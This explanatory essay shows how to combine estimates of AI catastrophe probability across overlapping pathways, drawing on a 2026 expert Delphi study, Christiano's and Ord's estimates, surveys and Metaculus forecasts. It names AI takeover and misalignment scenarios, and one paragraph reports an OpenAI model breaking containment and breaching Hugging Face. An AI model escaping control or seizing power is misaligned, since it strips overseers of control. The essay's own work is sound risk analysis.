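# Combining probability estimates of AI catastrophe across overlapping pathways

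## Why a list of risk estimates does not add up to a total

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in many ways. A terrorist group might use a model to design a pathogen, or an AI system might escape its developers' control and cause unintended damage. Researchers and forecasters have estimated the probabilities of many such routes, mostly one at a time. The people who decide how much to spend on prevention often want a single number, the probability that at least one route ends in catastrophe. The separate estimates alone are not enough to calculate it, because the routes overlap and share causes, and because the people who judge them have largely read the same arguments.

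### A panel's 24 estimates

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 categories of risk, including discrimination, fraud, weapons and environmental harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

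For each category in which they had relevant knowledge, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group behind the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the named risk between 2025 and 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it passed any one of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss above 100 billion dollars, and an intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The main scenario, "business as usual", assumed that companies and governments carry on as they are and add no further mitigations aimed at AI.

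Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories received a probability of at least 10%. The paper sets out five of them in detail:

| Risk category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
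| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The table lists the five categories with the highest mean severity, not the five with the highest probabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) conflates the two. The table omits misalignment, the category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The experts put misalignment at 9% in a second scenario with cost-effective mitigations, 8 points lower than under business as usual. The business-as-usual figure must therefore be about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information.

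Adding the eighteen figures of 10% or more does not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, since they sum to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that the panel did not assess that probability and that the outcomes are likely correlated, so nobody should take the figures to mean that the experts think some catastrophe highly probable. The researchers repeat the warning in MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), and advise against aggregating the figures at all. In the same release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, nonetheless calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability across so many areas. How much the number of areas should add to the worry depends on how far the categories describe different events.

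Some news coverage gave a total that the panel had not. The Australian outlet IDM wrote that the panel had found a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years, although no expert had estimated that overall risk. Axios reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous capabilities in weaponry or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. The "or" combines the top two rows of the table into one event, for which the panel gave no figure. Axios also mentioned only the threshold for deaths, although meeting any of the financial or intangible thresholds would have been enough.

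The advice not to aggregate is right for the figures as they stand. Combining them would require more information, and explaining what information requires defining some terms.

### Probabilities on a commuter's morning

Anna has a meeting at nine tomorrow. She takes a bus to the station and then a train, and a bad delay on either one will make her late. Her *credence* in an event is her own probability for it, a measure of how strongly she expects it. To make her credences concrete, imagine 100 mornings like tomorrow, divided up as she would expect:

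| | Train late | Train on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus late | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Bus on time | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

(No one has a hundred comparable worlds in which to count AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues stress that their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The rules for combining the numbers are the same either way.)

The totals in the margins are the *marginal probabilities*: 20% for a late bus, whether or not the train is late, and 10% for a late train, whether or not the bus is late. The *joint probability*, that both run late, is 8%. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event assuming another occurs. The train is late on 8 of the 20 mornings when the bus is late, or 40%. The bus is late on 8 of the 10 mornings when the train is late, or 80%. Confusing these two conditional probabilities can lead to serious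 errors.

What Anna cares about is the *union*, the event that at least one of the two runs late. Adding 20 and 10 counts the eight doubly bad mornings twice, so she subtracts them once:

P(bus or train late) = 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.22

The chance of at least one catastrophe among the study's 24 categories is likewise the probability of a union. (The footnote calls it a "joint probability", which in standard usage would mean that all the catastrophes happen together.)

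To get the joint probability, Anna multiplies one event's marginal by the other's conditional, 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. This multiplication rule always holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how an AI catastrophe could lead to permanent loss for humanity, uses the rule and notes that it does not assume independence. The popular shortcut of multiplying the two marginals does assume that the events are *independent*, meaning that learning of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If the bus and the train were independent, the train's chance of being late would still be 10% when the bus was late, both would run late on only 2 mornings in 100, and the union would be 28%.

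When Anna's bus is late, the probability of a problem with her train rises from 10% to 40%. This *positive dependence* lowers the union from 28%, its value under independence, to 22%. The marginals are 20% and 10% in both cases, so Anna could not have worked out the right total from them alone.

The link between the delays helps Anna because, with the probability of each delay held fixed, positive dependence concentrates the delays on fewer mornings. That lowers the chance that anything goes wrong and raises the chance that everything does, here from 2% to 8%. When disaster requires several things all to fail, positive dependence therefore makes it more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques, each with a failure probability of 0.1. If they failed independently, all ten would fail together with a probability of one in ten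 billion. If each fails exactly when the others do, the probability is still 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. Knowing that risks are correlated is therefore not a reason to lower or raise an estimate unless one also knows whether the catastrophe requires only one failure or all of them.

### Outcomes, pathways and drivers

Being late for the meeting is the *outcome*, the end state whose probability Anna wants to know. The late bus and the late train are *pathways*, ways the outcome could happen. Snow is usually the reason when both run late. It is a *driver*, a condition that changes the probability of several pathways at once. Adding snow to the list as a third item with its own percentage would be a mistake, because snow makes Anna late through the bus and the train, and the 22 mornings already include those delays.

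An outcome needs a definition before it can have a probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* requires anyone who applies its scheme to specify the event, the context in which the AI is used, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. The Delphi study defines its outcome in writing, but broadly. Saeri and colleagues concede that an authoritarian lock-in, which their scale places alongside one million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million, and that experts may have pictured different harms for the same category. They also cite forecasting tournaments that gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030 for a catastrophe defined as some 800 million deaths. Some of the gap between those figures and the Delphi study's 21.5% arises because specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than experienced forecasters do. But the two sets of estimates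 also concern different outcomes, and no method of combining them can correct for that.

Descriptions of pathways are usually based on threat models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes threat models as attempts to turn abstract worries into structured accounts of how harm could come about, including the actors and capabilities involved. The study's category of cyberattacks and weapons is one such pathway, in which people use AI to build or use something that does mass harm. A good account of a pathway can be very detailed and still not include a probability. The probability has to come from another source, because a vivid story is a poor basis for estimating it.

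Competitive dynamics look more like a driver of other risks. The definition the experts saw describes developers or states racing one another, which raises the risk that they release unsafe systems. Any catastrophe that results from a race presumably happens through an unsafe system or a weapon, each of which has its own line on the list. The same goes for governance failure, to which the experts gave about 14%. The 16.6% for competitive dynamics is the panel's probability that a race leads to catastrophic harm, not that a race takes place, and some of that harm is probably also counted in other rows of the table.

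The outcome can also occur without any of the listed pathways. Anna might oversleep and be late even though the bus and the train both ran on time. The union of the listed pathways equals the outcome only if the list is complete, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that not every catastrophic scenario fits neatly into their categories.

### Combining pathways and combining people

Anna's colleague Ben puts the chance that she will be late at 40%, while she puts it at 22%. If their manager wants one figure, they might average the two to get 31%. Combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one is called *pooling*. It is very different from Anna's earlier calculation, which combined her own probabilities for two different events, 20% for the bus and 10% for the train.

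People sometimes confuse combining the probabilities of different pathways with averaging different people's estimates of the same event. The chance that at least one pathway occurs can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. If Anna averaged her two pathways, she would get a 15% chance of being late, which is lower than the chance of a late bus alone. An average of people's estimates, however, can't be higher than the highest estimate. If the manager added Anna's 22% to Ben's 40%, as though each had found a separate way for Anna to be late, the result would be 62%, which is higher than either of them believes.

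Every percentage in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study is the mean of many experts' answers about one category. Nobody has combined these means across categories, and nobody can do so from the published means, because the experts gave no joint or conditional probabilities and a different group of them rated each category.

### What can enter twice

*Double counting* can occur in both operations, but what gets counted twice differs. When pathways are combined, the same possibility can be counted under more than one of them. Anna's eight doubly bad mornings are included in both the bus total and the train total. In the Delphi study, a bioweapon made with an AI's help plausibly belongs, according to the study itself, under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Subtracting the overlap corrects the total, if someone can estimate that overlap.

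When people's estimates are combined, what gets counted twice is usually a piece of evidence. Suppose Anna raises her own estimate after hearing Ben's 40%, then learns that Ben had only read the same snow forecast she had. She has counted one forecast twice. Subtracting joint probabilities won't fix this; she needs to know what Ben's opinion is based on. The Delphi method deliberately creates some of this overlap. From the second round on, the experts could read one another's reasons, which helps to clear up misunderstandings and lets people learn from arguments they had missed. It also means that agreement among a hundred experts in November is weaker evidence than a hundred separate confirmations. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* raises a similar difficulty about the arguments themselves. By some counts the field has as many as five partially overlapping worldviews, each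 with its own threat models, and simply tallying the arguments on each side does not work.

One person can make the same error alone. In July 2026 Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Someone who reads this might reasonably raise her probabilities of catastrophe from misalignment and from cyberattacks. But she would be wrong to combine the two as though they were independent, because both increases depend on the same reading of one incident. If that reading is mistaken, she would have to lower both estimates.

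## How pathways overlap by definition

Double counting often begins in the wording of the categories. If two categories cover some of the same events, adding their probabilities counts those events twice, however carefully each probability was estimated. Published lists of AI risks overlap in four ways: an event fits two categories, a driver is listed alongside the pathways it contributes to, one outcome includes another, or a catastrophe belongs on both a list of AI risks and a list of other risks.

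### Events that fit two categories

The Delphi study's AI-assisted bioweapon fits both the weapons and dangerous capabilities categories. To separate the two, Saeri and colleagues assign a harm to weapons if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and to dangerous capabilities if it could come about through any of misuse, misalignment or accident. But an attack by a terrorist who gets a pathogen design from a model meets both conditions, because he is using AI as a weapon and the same ability to design pathogens could also have done harm by accident.

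The 24 categories come from a review by Slattery and colleagues, who sorted most of the 1,725 risks they found in 74 existing frameworks, putting each in the single most relevant category. This gives readers one place to find each description, but it doesn't divide the probability of catastrophe among the categories. Under these definitions, an expert who has already counted bioweapon attacks under weapons has no reason to leave them out when she estimates the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

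### Drivers listed as pathways

Competitive dynamics is one of the study's categories, but it mostly drives the others. The panel seems to have agreed, since Saeri and colleagues report that experts named race pressures and first-mover advantages as factors behind the most severe risks.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also lists destructive competition as a separate scenario. It argues that competition rewards behaviour that helps competitors survive, even if all of them dislike the result, and that AI could intensify this. Such competition might be a genuine pathway. If companies had to hand every decision to AI systems to avoid bankruptcy, humans could lose control of the economy without any malfunction or attack.

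Asking exactly how a race would cause harm helps to tell whether it is a driver or a pathway. A race adds to the total probability only if it would cause harm in a way that isn't already on the list of pathways.

### Outcomes inside other outcomes

People often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", their probability of a terrible outcome from AI. The author of *Varieties of Doom* sometimes answered 12%, but with the caveat that "doom" conflated several different concepts. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave separate numbers for separate versions of the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his three main estimates:

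- 22% that AI takes over.
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.
- 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years.

These sum to 88%, but the sum means nothing, because the outcomes include one another. Christiano splits the 20% into 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the same 9%, and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. His numbers can therefore be rewritten as a partition, a list of cases of which exactly one must hold:

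| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive the ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die within ten years | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Each of the three estimates is a sum of rows in the table. Takeover is the first two rows, mass death is the first and third, and an irreversibly bad future is the first four. The chance of takeover or mass death is the total of the first three rows, 31%, and the formula for a union gives the same total, 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%.

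The table is more precise than Christiano's beliefs. The 22% includes takeovers that happen "some day further down the line", while the deaths have a ten-year limit. If AI took over in year five and most people died in year twelve, the case would go in the second row. The table therefore doesn't show that Christiano thinks exactly half of takeovers kill most people. When a reader asked about the dates, he replied that nearly all of his takeover probability falls within ten years, but his views were too imprecise to draw the distinction. He also assumed that if most people died for other reasons, humanity's future would be ruined, although by "most" he meant only more than half. He told readers to treat all the numbers as having half a significant figure.

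For the partition to be complete, the 54% in the last row must cover every outcome not in the other rows, good or not, though it is easy to misread as the probability of a good future. One commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* imagines a dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. That future is neither good nor irreversibly bad, so it belongs in the last row.

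### Catastrophes on two lists

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chances of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years. He gives about 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and he puts engineered pandemics on another line. Michael Aird, a researcher who reviewed the estimates, asked which AI failures the 1 in 10 covers. He distinguished five candidates:

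- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want.
- Systems that are trying, but make a catastrophic mistake.
- Systems that faithfully serve an operator who is malicious or hungry for power.
- Systems that pursue what humanity believes it values, when what it really values is something else.
- Systems with no goals of their own that cause harm as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

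Ord's text supports more than one answer. He concentrates on an AI system seizing control, which he finds the most plausible route, but also mentions developers who want to win wars or maximise profits. He later names a gradual handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse as "other threats".

Aird saw three possibilities. Ord's 1 in 10 could cover all five failures, only some of them with the rest negligible, or only some of them with the rest posing a serious risk that Ord never estimated. Aird doubted that Ord would have ignored much as negligible, since the same table has an entry of one in a billion. The total risk from AI is about 10% if the figure covers everything, but 10% is only a lower limit if Ord left out serious risks.

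The same question determines whether the AI line overlaps with the others. If the 1 in 10 includes misuse, a pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen could go on the AI line or the pandemic line. If it includes side effects, a nuclear war that starts because AI has undermined deterrence could go on the AI line or the nuclear one. Leaving these cases out of the AI line would avoid the overlap, but then the line would no longer measure how much danger AI adds.

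Comparing different people's estimates raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had compiled a database of such estimates, warned that most aren't directly comparable. Joe Carlsmith's estimate, for instance, covers only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070.

### Rules for choosing one cause

The obvious remedy for overlap is a rule that assigns every catastrophe to exactly one category. One hard case for testing such rules begins with two states racing to build more powerful AI. One of them fears that it is losing, so it uses a model to design a pathogen and releases it, killing a billion people.

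| Rule | Where the case goes | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| By first cause | Competitive dynamics | The pathogen, and the chance to stop it with better biosecurity |
| By final mechanism | Engineered pandemics | The model and the race |
| By what would not have happened without AI | AI, if the state could not have made the pathogen otherwise | The race and the state's decision, which were also necessary |

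Classifying a catastrophe by its first cause is difficult because that cause has causes too. The race may have grown out of a rivalry older than AI, in which case the catastrophe arguably belongs under "conflict between states" and not on the AI list. Starting from the first event that involves an AI system would stop this regress, but the classification would then depend on whether the race or the design of the pathogen counts as that event.

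The final mechanism is much easier to establish, because doctors can tell what people died of. Classifying catastrophes this way is probably right for someone planning hospitals or vaccine stocks. But it is nearly useless for measuring the risk from AI, because AI is rarely the direct cause of death. If a hostile AI system took over the world by releasing a pathogen, that too would count as a pandemic. The AI category could be almost empty even if AI had led to every catastrophe on the list.

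The best way to separate AI risks from other risks is to ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI. When the answer is uncertain, we can still assign it a probability. For example, if a state used an AI model to build a bioweapon, and its own scientists would have succeeded without the model in four out of ten versions of the case, those four count as ordinary bioweapons risk and the other six as AI risk.

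The same rule, which counts a catastrophe under any pathway that was necessary for it, fails within the list of AI pathways because a catastrophe can have several necessary conditions. Suppose a state releases a pathogen that could not have been made without an AI model, and does so only because it is in an AI race. If misuse and racing are both on the list, the rule counts the whole catastrophe under each.

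Another option is to split a disaster between categories. In the prediction market *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, traders bet on disasters including AI, nuclear events and pandemics. If AI instigates one of the others, the market resolves equally to AI and to the main source of human harm. If designing the pathogen counts as instigating the pandemic, the hard case would be half AI and half pandemic. The shares always sum to 100% but are hard to interpret, because a 50% share for AI could mean that AI alone causes half of all disasters or that it instigates every one of them.

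Christiano largely avoids the question of blame by counting deaths according to when they happen. His 9% estimate covers mass deaths that follow directly from building powerful AI and those that merely happen during the rapid change soon afterwards. The hard case kills too few people to count. A version that killed most of humanity would count if it happened during that period, whatever the model contributed, but not if it happened before anyone had built powerful AI.

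When dividing a total probability among pathways, having an order of priority matters more than the exact rule. For example, someone listing pathways could count any catastrophe involving an AI takeover under takeover, any remaining catastrophe involving a war under war, and any remaining deliberate attack under misuse, so that nothing counts twice. The probability for misuse then means "misuse without a takeover or a war", which is lower than the probability that misuse plays a part.

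### Starting from the total

The methods so far start with a probability for each pathway. A forecaster can instead work top-down, first estimating the probability of any AI catastrophe and then how likely each pathway is to be responsible, given that a catastrophe has occurred. If she gives 10% for the total and 30% for misuse's share, her probability of a catastrophe from misuse is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. As long as her shares sum to 100%, the pathway probabilities can't add up to more than the total.

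In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett put the second question to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. They published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The 75 who replied were to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to give a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other scenarios":

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
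- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The researchers disagreed sharply about how likely the five scenarios were, although the median answers were all between 10% and 12.5%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die). The highest median probability, 20%, went to "other scenarios", so a list of only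 the five named ones would have missed a good deal.

These medians sum to between 70% and 82.5%, even though the question was how to divide 100%. This can happen when every respondent's answers sum to 100%. If three people each give 60% to a different one of three scenarios and 20% to each of the other two, all three medians are 20% and sum to 60%. In the survey, the medians for the three scenarios about misaligned AI sum to at most 37.5%, whereas the median respondent's own total for the three was 50%. The means sum to only slightly more than 100%, with 15 to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for the rest. The small excess may be due to rounding, or to respondents being told to skip scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour.

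Some scenarios took priority over others. The scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases in which either of the other two misalignment scenarios also occurred, and misuse excluded wars that AI had brought about. The state's release of the pathogen would therefore count as war if the race had turned into a war, and otherwise as misuse. But the descriptions gave no rule for classifying, for example, a case in which an AI system gains power by provoking a war between humans. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged problems with the scenarios' exclusivity and called the results mere "signposts".

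The total that respondents had to divide was also unclear. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, if anyone had built it in time. The researchers replied that they did mean to include such cases and should have said so. Another reader objected that this combines the harm from too much AI with the harm from too little. The definition is an extreme version of the rule about what would have happened without AI, because it also counts catastrophes that better AI would have prevented.

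Shares are also easy to misread. Among respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for the single hostile AI since entering the field, but they may not have come to think it less likely in absolute terms. According to the survey's discussion, they may only have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

The answers are six years old and reflect what the field believed in 2020. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for shares of a total in their larger, more recent Delphi study, but one question came a little closer. Each expert chose the three categories that worried them most for the period to 2030, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. These are percentages of experts, and each expert made three choices, so they can't serve as shares of a catastrophe.

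### The Metaculus questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus has applied the top-down method to a wider range of risks. Since October 2018, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has asked forecasters, for one cause after another, whether a global catastrophe would be due to it if one occurred. The series' creator, in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, defines a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10% of the human population within five years. Between late 2024 and late 2025 the forecasts included these:

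| Cause in the Metaculus question | Median share | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 35% | 371 |
| Nuclear war | 26% | 244 |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 220 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 30 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 9% | 265 |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 182 |

The six shares sum to 115.6%, and natural pandemics would add more. At around the same time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that any such catastrophe would happen by 2100. Multiplying that by AI's share gives 10.5% for an AI catastrophe. Doing the same for all six causes and adding the results gives 34.7%, which is more than the 30% forecast for any catastrophe.

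The use of medians doesn't explain the excess here, because the mean forecasts for AI and nuclear war were higher than the medians, at 39.9% and 30.3%. A likelier reason is that the questions were answered separately by different groups of people, and someone who answered only one had no need to keep the total within 100%. Overlap may also have contributed, since a forecaster could reasonably blame both AI and nuclear weapons for a nuclear war that an AI system started. We can't tell from the sum alone how much each reason matters. Scaling all the shares down to total 100% would cut nanotechnology in the same proportion as AI and nuclear war, even if all the overlap were between those two.

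The forecasts are also ambiguous about whether they concern only the first catastrophe. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that there could be a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a biological one in 2060. Both causes would then be responsible for a catastrophe by 2100, so the shares would have to sum to 100% only if the questions concerned the first one. The post also gives a combined 1.9% chance of near extinction next to a table, updated in September 2023, that gives 3.39% for AI alone. The combined figure presumably predates the update, because the chance of near extinction from any cause can't be lower than the chance from AI alone.

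AI's share later fell to 28% and then to 25%, as the number of forecasters rose above 400. As with the 2020 survey, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a smaller risk. If the total risk of catastrophe had risen from 30% to 42% over the same period, a 25% share would still have meant a 10.5% chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Catastrophes with no single cause

All of these methods assume that someone could assign a catastrophe to a cause. That may not be possible for what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls *accumulative* risk, which builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with *decisive* risk, which consists of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

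Her main example is set in 2040. Manipulation by AI, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations have weakened society for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

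None of the rules for choosing one cause works well for this story. The five pressures grew together, so there is no clear first cause. The final mechanism is a war, or perhaps the cyberattack, but a healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. The rule that counts a factor as a cause only if the collapse would not have happened without it can give absurd results. Suppose the probability of such a collapse is 2%. If it requires all five pressures and the attack, the rule assigns 2% to each of the six, for a total of 12%. Now suppose that any four of the pressures would have been enough, and all five are present. Removing any one of them would change nothing, so the rule assigns none of the 2% to any of the five, although together they made the collapse possible.

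It makes more sense to give the collapse a single probability and treat the five pressures as drivers of it than to assign each pressure a share. The shares would sum to 100%, but if someone assigned 30% of the collapse to manipulation and 10% to surveillance, it is hard to see what would make those figures right or wrong.

The broader division between decisive and accumulative risks is more promising because it needs only two categories, but these can also overlap. Institutions that AI has weakened for a decade might fail to stop a hostile system they could once have contained. The takeover would be abrupt, but it would also result from a long decline. The hard case has the same problem, because Kasirzadeh includes AI-designed pathogens among the insecurities of 2040, and releasing one could trigger a collapse.

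One could separate the two types by asking whether the same final event would have been an existential catastrophe in a society as resilient as today's. If so, the risk is decisive, and if not, it is accumulative. This partitions the risks in principle, though the answer would often be very uncertain. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risks are too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor and simulate how disruptions combine. She doesn't estimate probabilities for either type.

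Some existing estimates may leave out accumulative risks entirely. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" for a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Read strictly, that definition excludes a slow collapse like the one in her example. Anyone starting from an estimate based on that definition would have to add a probability for such a collapse, with no overlap to subtract.

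## What separate probabilities imply about the total

Suppose a forecaster has a probability for each pathway but doesn't know how likely the pathways are to occur together. She can calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that at least one occurs, but not its exact value.

### The lowest and highest possible totals

Anna's bus is late on 20 mornings in 100 and her train is late on 10. She has a delay on at least 20 mornings, because the bus alone is late that often. The most she could have is 30, if the bus and train are never late on the same morning. Without more information, the total probability of a delay could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

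The same reasoning works for any number of events. The union is at least as probable as the most probable event, and at most as probable as the sum of them all, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1:

max P(Aᵢ) ≤ P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ min(1, P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ))

The upper limit is called Boole's inequality, or the union bound. Maurice Fréchet derived explicit limits of this kind in 1935. The marginal probabilities alone can't give a tighter limit in either direction, because the total can equal either limit. It equals the largest marginal if the other events happen only when the most probable one does, and it equals the sum if no two events ever happen together.

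The lower limit is useful to anyone who has studied only one pathway. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) concentrate on scenarios in which AI takes over the world's key decisions, and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. They conclude that the total risk must be greater than their analysis covers. It can't be smaller, but it exceeds the takeover risk only by the probability that an accident or misuse leads to catastrophe without a takeover. That could be much lower than the overall probability of catastrophe from accidents or misuse.

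### How overlaps narrow the range

For two events, subtracting the overlap once gives the exact total. With three, the overlaps themselves overlap:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Suppose Anna also oversleeps on 5 mornings in 100. On two of those mornings the bus is also late, and on one of those two the train is late too. The three marginals sum to 35%. The overlaps are 8% for bus and train, 2% for bus and oversleeping, and 1% for train and oversleeping, and subtracting them leaves 24%. But the morning when all three go wrong has been added three times and subtracted three times, so Anna has to add it back, which brings the total to 25%.

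This is the *inclusion-exclusion formula*. It extends to any number of events by alternately adding and subtracting the probabilities of overlaps among more and more events, but it soon becomes impractical. Five pathways require 31 probabilities, and the Delphi study's 24 categories would require more than 16 million.

A forecaster who stops early can still bound the total. By the Bonferroni inequalities, the running total is at or above the true total after the single events, at or below it after the pairs, and so on alternately. Anna's running totals are 35%, 24% and 25%. If she knew only the probabilities of the single events and the pairs, she could say that the total was between 24% and 35%.

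She can also lower the upper limit, using a method David Hunter published in 1976. She starts with the 20% for the bus. The train is late on 10 mornings, but the bus is also late on 8 of them, so the train adds only 2. Oversleeping adds at most 3 of its 5 mornings, because the bus already accounts for the other 2. The total is therefore at most 25%. For each event after the first, Hunter's method subtracts its overlap with one event already counted. The upper limit is lowest when the subtracted overlaps have the largest total. Together with the Bonferroni limit, Hunter's method narrows Anna's range from 20–35% to 24–25%.

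### What independence assumes

If the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is the product of the chances that each one doesn't. The chance of at least one is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This formula assumes independence, which is a specific claim about how events overlap and is wrong for Anna's bus and train. People often use the formula when they know nothing about how events are related, as though independence were a neutral assumption.

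The figure calculated by assuming independence isn't an upper limit either. The total is lower than that figure if the pathways are positively dependent, but it equals the sum of their probabilities if they are mutually exclusive. The four bad cases in the partition of Paul Christiano's estimates are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities of 11%, 11%, 9% and 15% add up to a total of 46%. Assuming independence would give only 38.7%.

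The formula can fail even when every pair of events is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three events: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Each has a probability of 50%, and any two are independent. The formula gives an 87.5% probability that at least one occurs, but the true probability is 100%, because if neither coin lands heads, the two match.

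### The five Delphi figures

Saeri and colleagues reported business-as-usual probabilities of 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8% for the five categories with the highest mean severity. Three simple assumptions about how these catastrophes are related give very different totals:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one of the five by 2030 |
|---|---|
| The other four happen only if dangerous capabilities also cause a catastrophe | 21.5% |
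| All five are independent | 63.0% |
| No two ever happen together | 89.9% |

The first assumption is hard to believe because the false information category includes errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. If such errors cost the world more than 100 billion dollars, they would count as a catastrophe even if no system had a dangerous capability.

The assumption behind the 89.9% fails because the weapons and dangerous capabilities categories overlap. The independence assumption fails for the same reason. It implies that if AI-enabled weapons caused a catastrophe, the chance of one from dangerous capabilities would still be only 21.5%, even though some weapons catastrophes would also be catastrophes from dangerous capabilities.

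Nobody asked the experts about the union, so none of the three totals is their view. Even the lower limit isn't strictly the opinion of any one group, because the group of experts differed between categories. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics. If the same people had rated every category, their average probability for the union would have to be at least as high as their average for dangerous capabilities.

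The limits are also uncertain because the means used to calculate them are uncertain. If every mean were at the bottom of its 95% interval, the lower limit would be 16.9%. If every mean were at the top, the sum would be 118.4%, so the upper limit would be 100%.

The 89.9% sum is also not an upper limit on the risk of AI catastrophe in general, because it leaves out the other 19 categories. Adding misalignment alone, at about 17%, takes the sum past 100%. The experts gave at least 10% to 18 categories and more than 5% to the other six, so treating all 24 as independent would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 93%.

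That figure depends partly on how finely the list is divided. Saeri and colleagues note that the weapons category ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools, and that dividing the categories further would have overburdened the experts. Suppose they had split the weapons category in two, and the experts who gave 21% to the whole had given 15% to each half because they expected the two kinds of catastrophe to overlap. The independence formula would then give 66.2% for the list instead of 63.0%, even though the experts' views were the same.

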